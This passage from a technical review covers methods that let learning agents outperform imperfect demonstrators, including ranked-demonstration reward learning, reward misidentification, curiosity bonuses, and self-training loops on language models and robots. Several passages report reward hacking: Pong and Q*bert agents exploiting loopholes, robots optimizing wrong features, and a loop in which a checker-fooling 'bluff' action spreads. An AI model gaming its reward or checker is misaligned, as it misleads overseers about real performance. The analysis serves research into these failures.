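The four numbers $c$, $k$, $x_0$ and $y_0$ set the curve's height, steepness and position. SSRR then trains a new reward function so that each noisy run's total reward matches the curve, and uses reinforcement learning to optimize a policy for it. The curve smooths out errors in the rough reward. Chen and colleagues chose this shape because it fitted the true performance of noisy policies almost perfectly across ten games and robot tasks.

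| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For both methods, the researchers trained five reward functions and used the one that correlated best with the true reward. A user who knew the true reward well enough to do this wouldn't need to learn a reward function.

They also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis by moving it by hand through five demonstrations. The robot's successful shots were 32% faster than the demonstrated ones and had more spin. But the robot may have been less reliable, since only 75% of its attempts succeeded, while all five demonstrated shots had cleared the net.

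Noise can't make a policy much worse than random, although much worse behavior may exist. A random HalfCheetah policy stays roughly in place, for example, while a worse one could run backward. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, therefore made poorer policies in other ways, such as training on fewer demonstrations or using smaller networks. The best variant scored 8,022 on HalfCheetah, where the best demonstration scored 1,246. On Ant, all three variants scored about 950, below the best demonstration's 1,559. One of the learned Ant rewards had a correlation of 0.94 with the true reward, so a reward that closely matches the true one on test runs doesn't guarantee a good policy.

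### High scores from the wrong goal

Learned rewards are most reliable for behavior similar to the ranked demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximize the predicted reward, which may lead to very different behavior. If the learned reward is too high for some behavior, the policy tends to learn that behavior.

In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favored long games with no clear winner. The demonstrations all came from losing games, in which a better player may take longer to lose, so a game's length probably indicated how well it was played. T-REX's average score of −2 beat the best demonstration's −6, so it outperformed its demonstrators by the usual test, although it had learned to prolong the game rather than to win.

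In the game Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored zero. Brown and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity.

The huge Q\*bert scores are harder to interpret. In the game, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their color while a snake called Coily chases the player. The T-REX program found that it could earn points repeatedly by luring Coily off the edge, a tactic that no demonstration showed. The D-REX program exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

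These programs achieved the demonstrator's goal better than the demonstrator did if that goal was to score points, but they may have missed it if the goal was to clear the pyramid level by level. The rankings can't show which goal the demonstrator had, because a higher score in the demonstrations could serve either one.

The scores are poor evidence that the learner inferred the demonstrator's intention. T-REX's reward for Q\*bert did not accurately predict the scores of runs that outperformed the demonstrations, yet optimizing it led to a score 40 times that of the best demonstration. Rewarding survival alone also produced more than 17,000 points. The programs seem to have reached a high-scoring part of the game while optimizing something other than the score.

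### Rewards that depend on the wrong feature

A larger ranking doesn't necessarily prevent such errors. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward functions for three simulated robot-arm tasks, each on more than 52,000 comparisons. They took the comparisons from the true reward, and made runs of varying quality by adding noise to a well-trained program. The learned rewards ranked new runs of the same kind accurately, but often produced terrible policies:

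| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon toward the back of the head also brought it closer to the mouth. A reward for moving in that direction therefore ranked the runs correctly. When the robot optimized this reward, it moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The running robot was meant to continue the trend beyond the recorded range, but the spoon should have stopped at the mouth, and the rankings didn't show whether a trend should continue or stop.

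The arm meant to reach a target folded up and spun very fast. Under the learned reward, this spinning scored 45.0 and the truly good policy only 3.4, so reinforcement learning was not at fault. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speed, helped considerably. Tien and colleagues also recommend more varied data and asking for new comparisons during training, so that a person can reject odd behavior when it first appears.

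*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion. It mentions a similar mistake in ordinary reinforcement learning, in the game CoinRun. The coin is always at the right-hand end during training, so a program can learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) criticize the theory of ranking methods for guaranteeing better performance but not the right reward. They construct datasets that come arbitrarily close to determining the right rewards, and show that a ranking method still learns a wrong one, with an error that doesn't shrink even as the datasets get closer. A strict ranking also can't handle two demonstrators who are equally good overall but excel at different tasks.

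Their alternative asks for a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. If demonstrator $k$ falls short by at most $\epsilon_k$, the learner keeps only the rewards for which

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) - J(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k$$

where $J$ is the return under the candidate reward. Suppose a warehouse driver is at most ten points below the best possible average. Any reward under which another policy would beat that driver by more than ten points must be wrong. With several demonstrators, only rewards that satisfy every limit remain. Kim and colleagues prove that this can recover the right rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators' behavior is varied enough.

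This replaces the ranking with information that may be harder to get. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes very little. The limits also can't rule out a reward that is the same everywhere, because every demonstrator would be optimal under it. A ranking rules out that reward immediately, whereas Kim and colleagues need extra rules to avoid it.

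### Demonstrators limited by their equipment

Some joysticks limit even a skilled operator to moving a robot arm along one axis at a time. The arm can move along several at once, so a learner that correctly infers the operator's target can take a shorter route.

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, infer the goal without a ranking of runs. They assume that each demonstration ends at the goal, so later situations are closer to it than earlier ones. A network $f$ learns to estimate this closeness, with a target for step $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ steps of

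$$f(s_t) = \delta^{T-t}$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.95$, the goal has a value of 1, a situation 10 steps before it 0.60, and one 20 steps before it 0.36. The reward for a move is the increase in $f$. It depends only on the situations before and after the move, so the learner can use actions that the operator's controls didn't allow.

An earlier method based on the same idea set $f$ to zero in situations that no demonstration covered, which discouraged the learner from leaving the demonstrated path, even for a shortcut. Li and colleagues instead fill in values of $f$ along the learner's route. Suppose the learner leaves the demonstrated path 20 steps from the goal and rejoins it 5 moves later, 10 steps from the goal. The method treats the situations in between as 18, 16, 14 and 12 steps away, so each move counts as two steps of progress. Because later rewards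 count for less, the faster route earns more.

To decide which values to trust, the method runs the network several times with random parts switched off. If the estimates for a situation agree about as well as they do on the demonstrations, the method treats that situation as a fixed point and interpolates values between such points.

Li and colleagues tested their method in a small grid world. The demonstrators could move only north, south, east and west, and went along two edges of the grid, but the learner could also move diagonally. Their method found the diagonal shortcut, while the methods they compared it with stayed on the demonstrated path. When a real robot arm had to pick up an object, their policy took 12 seconds, while a policy that simply cloned joystick demonstrations took 100. In another of their tests, which involved pushing an object, SSRR didn't learn a successful policy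 from such constrained demonstrations.

The operators in these demonstrations reach the right goal and are inefficient only in their route, which is convenient for inferring the goal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a clearly defined goal state. It wouldn't suit a task such as running as far as possible, which has no final state to aim for.

### Rewarding exploration

Some methods go beyond the demonstrations by rewarding the learner for trying new things. ILDE, a method from Zhao and colleagues, combines three rewards: one for behavior that resembles the demonstrations, one for reaching situations the learner has rarely visited, and a curiosity reward for events that a model trained on the demonstrations fails to predict.

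The learner saw very little of the demonstrator, an expert program. Each recording covered only a tenth of the program's play before it first lost a life. Even so, ILDE outscored the expert in all six Atari games tested, with an average of 5.33 times the expert's score. Leaving out some of the rewards shows which ones mattered:

| Rewards used | Games in which the learner beat the expert | Average score relative to the expert |
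|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 of 6 | 0.37 |
| Imitation and rare situations | 2 of 6 | 0.64 |
| Curiosity | 5 of 6 | 4.87 |
| Imitation and curiosity | 4 of 6 | 3.50 |
| Curiosity and rare situations | 5 of 6 | 4.71 |
| All three | 6 of 6 | 5.33 |

Curiosity accounts for most of the gain, and the imitation reward adds little. The scores varied widely between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

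Zhao and colleagues say that ILDE succeeds partly because seeking novelty tends to score points. In many Atari games, a player who keeps reaching new screens and enemies also earns more. ILDE's advantage over the other methods was smaller on simulated robot tasks, where novelty is a poorer guide to the reward.

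## Imitating the imitator's own best attempts

A learner with a reliable way to check its results doesn't have to infer a reward and can make its own demonstrations. The imitator attempts a task many times, a checker picks out the successes, and the imitator learns to copy them. The improved imitator then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. Each round is a form of filtered cloning that uses new recordings of the imitator's own behavior.

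The learner would not improve without the checker. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, points out that training a policy only to copy its past behavior would teach it to repeat its mistakes.

### Three rounds of the loop

Suppose an imitator chooses between two actions. The better one succeeds 80% of the time and the worse one 40%, but the people it learned from usually chose the worse one, so it starts by choosing the better action only 25% of the time. Its success rate is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 50%. The better action accounts for 0.2/0.5 = 40% of the successes, so a perfect clone of the successes chooses it 40% of the time and succeeds 56% of the time. Repeating the calculation gives:

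| Rounds | Chooses the better action | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 56% |
| 2 | 57% | 63% |
| 3 | 73% | 69% |
| 7 | 98% | 79% |

The better action is twice as likely to succeed, so each round doubles its odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, 4:3 and 8:3. For tasks with several steps, each round applies the Bayes formula from return conditioning, with success as the requested return:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s) = \pi_k(a|s)\,\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{V_k(s)}$$

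where $Q_k$ is the success rate after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V_k$ is the average success rate from that situation, both under the policy of round $k$. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that under fairly mild conditions, repeating this update eventually leads to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already tries.

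An action that starts with zero probability therefore stays there, however good it is. Rare actions take many rounds to become common. If the better action started at one in a million, it would need 20 rounds to reach 50%. Progress is also slow when actions have similar success rates. In an example from *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, two equally common actions succeed 50.5% and 49.5% of the time. The better one would need about 110 rounds to reach 90%.

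A real loop also has a limited number of attempts to learn from. If the imitator in the table makes ten attempts in the first round, there is an 11% chance that none succeeds using the better action. A perfect clone of the successes would then never choose that action.

The gains in the table continue for many rounds because each action succeeds only some of the time. A written answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, and stays that way. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, a perfect clone of its correct answers solves it every time after one round, and a second round has nothing to add. A problem that the model never solves contributes no examples at all. With a perfect fit, any later gain must therefore come from generalization, when practice on the solved problems helps the model solve a new one. (Real models fit imperfectly, so further rounds may also help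 with problems they already solve sometimes.)

### Language models that learn from their own solutions

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. They gave it a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for thousands of other questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer, trained the original model on it, and used the new model to write the next round of reasoning.

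The clearest case of generalization was addition. GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums. It then learned one length at a time, doing poorly on each length until it could handle the one before. The loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems, so the researchers added hints. They showed the model the correct answer to a problem it had failed, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and trained it on the reasoning as if there had been no hint. With hints, accuracy on two-digit sums reached 32% after one round. After 16 rounds, the model solved 89.5% of sums of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to answer directly. After further training on longer sums, it also solved many 9- and 10-digit sums, longer than any in its training data.

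| Method | Commonsense questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Training on the answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

STaR surpassed its starting point but not people, who get 89% of the commonsense questions right. In a small test, though, crowd workers preferred its explanations to human-written ones. Zelikman and colleagues think this mostly shows how hard it is to get good explanations from people.

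*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) compared the loop directly with imitating people. Its version, ReST-EM, used Google's larger PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. The model wrote many solutions to each problem, whereas STaR's wrote one. Training on the solutions that passed the check improved the models much more than training on human-written solutions, possibly because a model can produce many different correct solutions to the same problem. The improvement shrank after a couple of rounds, perhaps because the models were overfitting to a small set of problems.

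### Robots that learn from their own trials

Because a robot's attempts are expensive and even failed ones contain useful information, *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) keeps all of them. Its model, from Physical Intelligence, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. After each batch of trials, a person labels every episode as a success or a failure. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and its predictions are used to estimate each action's advantage. The policy then trains on all the episodes, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input, and is given the positive label when it acts. This is close to the method of Frans and colleagues, but repeats the process with new trials. Human operators can also step in during a trial, and their corrections are always labeled positive.

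Folding T-shirts and shorts best isolated the effect of the loop, because it used no corrections. Two rounds of 300 trials raised the number of successful folds per hour by 50%. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second mainly made the robot faster. Each round of building cardboard boxes used 600 unaided trials and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second. On espresso making and a harder laundry task, the trials more than doubled output and roughly halved the failure rate.

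A further test was whether the loop could remove one particular mistake. The robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 trials, it succeeded 97% of the time. In another comparison, AWR, the weighted cloning method, produced a much slower policy from the same laundry data.

The main comparisons are with earlier policies, so they show improvement over plain imitation but not necessarily over the people who operated the robots. Amin and colleagues call their method's exploration "largely greedy". The robot finds new solutions only through random variation in its own behavior or human corrections.

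In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) used the trials of these specialized policies to help train one general model. They labeled each episode with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. To run the model, they prompted it for the highest quality, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of episodes reached. It matched the specialists on their own tasks, and it folded more laundry and produced more boxes per hour. Leaving out either the robots' own trials or the labels made it worse on every task. Because the prompt specified an unusually high speed, some of the model's advantage over the specialists may come from imitating their best runs more consistently.

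In the one comparison with people, the general model folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, and did as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with that robot. The operators might have improved with practice.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether training on checked attempts gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. A common test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

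$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If training raises the model's single-attempt success rate to 50%, pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues used this test in 2025 to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarizes their findings as showing that standard training often raised pass@1 but failed to raise pass@k for large $k$, and sometimes lowered it. To see how pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls, suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 100% but lowers the second to 0%. Pass@1, the average accuracy on one attempt, rises from 16% to 50%, while pass@256 falls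 from over 99% to 50%.

This supports the view that training mostly shifts probability among solutions the model could already find. Brun and Sun's theorem seems to support it too, but a language model usually gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so in theory almost nothing is excluded from the start. The practical limit is whether a correct solution turns up in a realistic number of attempts.

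On the other side, Singh and colleagues found that their loop improved pass@k as well as single-attempt accuracy, although a gain at small $k$ would be compatible with Yue and colleagues' results. STaR's progress from short sums to long ones is stronger evidence, because the model learned to solve problems it had almost never solved before.

The curriculum paper accepts the diagnosis but argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities. If none of the model's attempts at a problem is correct, standard training has nothing to reinforce, so it gets no signal from the problems that require new reasoning. The paper concludes that training needs some outside structure first.

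I think the two sides are closer than they seem, because in long tasks greater reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts, so someone who tested it 256 times would almost certainly conclude that it can't solve the problem. At 99% per step, it completes the proof 37% of the time. The model couldn't reach 99% by practicing only on the long proof, because it would almost never succeed. But it already completes 20-step proofs 12% of the time, and could improve on those first. This works only if the long proof needs the same kinds of steps as the short ones. If it needs an idea that the model never produces, practice on short proofs won't supply it.

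### Faulty checkers and lost variety

Checkers make mistakes, and the loop amplifies them. Suppose the earlier example has a third action, a bluff that never succeeds but that the checker accepts 90% of the time. The imitator starts by choosing the bluff 1% of the time, the better action 25% and the worse one 74%. Its real success rate rises from about 50% to 73% over the first six or seven rounds. The bluff then begins to replace the better action, and after 28 rounds the real success rate is only 38%. This decline doesn't show in the share of attempts the checker accepts, which rises throughout and reaches 85%.

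A checker that looks only at final answers also accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The commonsense questions in *STaR* have five options, so a guess is right about 20% of the time. Sampling at higher temperatures produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and on addition the model's written steps eventually became meaningless and it stopped improving. Singh and colleagues dropped hints from their method because in early tests hints led to many more correct answers with faulty reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding answers alone doesn't ensure that the written reasoning supports the answer, or even that the answer depends on it.

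The loop can also reduce variety. In theory, two equally successful solutions keep the same relative shares. With few samples, though, one will be more common by chance. The next round starts from that imbalance, and over many rounds the other solution may disappear. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes a related problem called entropy collapse, in which a model becomes overconfident early in reinforcement learning and stops exploring. The loop may also make a model's confidence less informative. *EpiCaR* (2026) says STaR's approach often harms calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

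STaR, ReST-EM and π\*0.6 all retrain from an earlier model in each round instead of continuing from the latest one. Singh and colleagues found that this gave ReST-EM similar results on the trained task but much better results on related ones. Amin and colleagues found that it helped prevent drift in π\*0.6.

### Where imitation becomes reinforcement learning

Training on one's own successes uses the same loss as behavioral cloning, but it also improves the success rate that reinforcement learning tries to maximize. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe the cloning objective as a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when rewards are sparse. One can derive such a bound from the fact that $u \ge 1 + \ln u$ for any positive $u$. If $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the new policy's success rate satisfies

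$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[r\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[r \ln \pi_{\text{new}}\right] + \text{constant}$$

where the averages are over the old policy's attempts. The right side, apart from the constant, is what cloning the successes maximizes. In the first round of the two-action example, the bound guarantees a success rate of 52.7%, and the actual rate is 56%. The bound becomes looser as the new policy moves away from the old one. Qin and Springenberg reweight the examples to get a tighter bound, and report 66.7% on the 2024 AIME.

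The connection is even closer if the imitator makes new attempts after every small update. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves that each update then points in the same direction as an update from REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm. STaR and ReST-EM differ from REINFORCE mainly in making many updates between batches of attempts.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms also learn from failures, which STaR and ReST-EM discard. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that discarding failures keeps training stable, because lowering the probability of bad attempts can ruin a model. But discarding them also wastes information. NVIDIA's NFT is a supervised method that also learns from failures. It outperformed leading reinforcement learning algorithms on mathematics with 7-billion-parameter models, and is mathematically equivalent to one of them, GRPO, when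 every update uses fresh attempts.

The loss function therefore isn't enough to tell whether a method counts as imitation, and the source of the information is a better guide. In the two-action example, the demonstrators supplied the starting policy, which succeeds 50% of the time. All the improvement beyond that came from the checker, because accepting attempts at random would leave the policy unchanged on average. The imitator still copies behavior, but once a checker scores its new attempts, it also learns something the demonstrations didn't contain.
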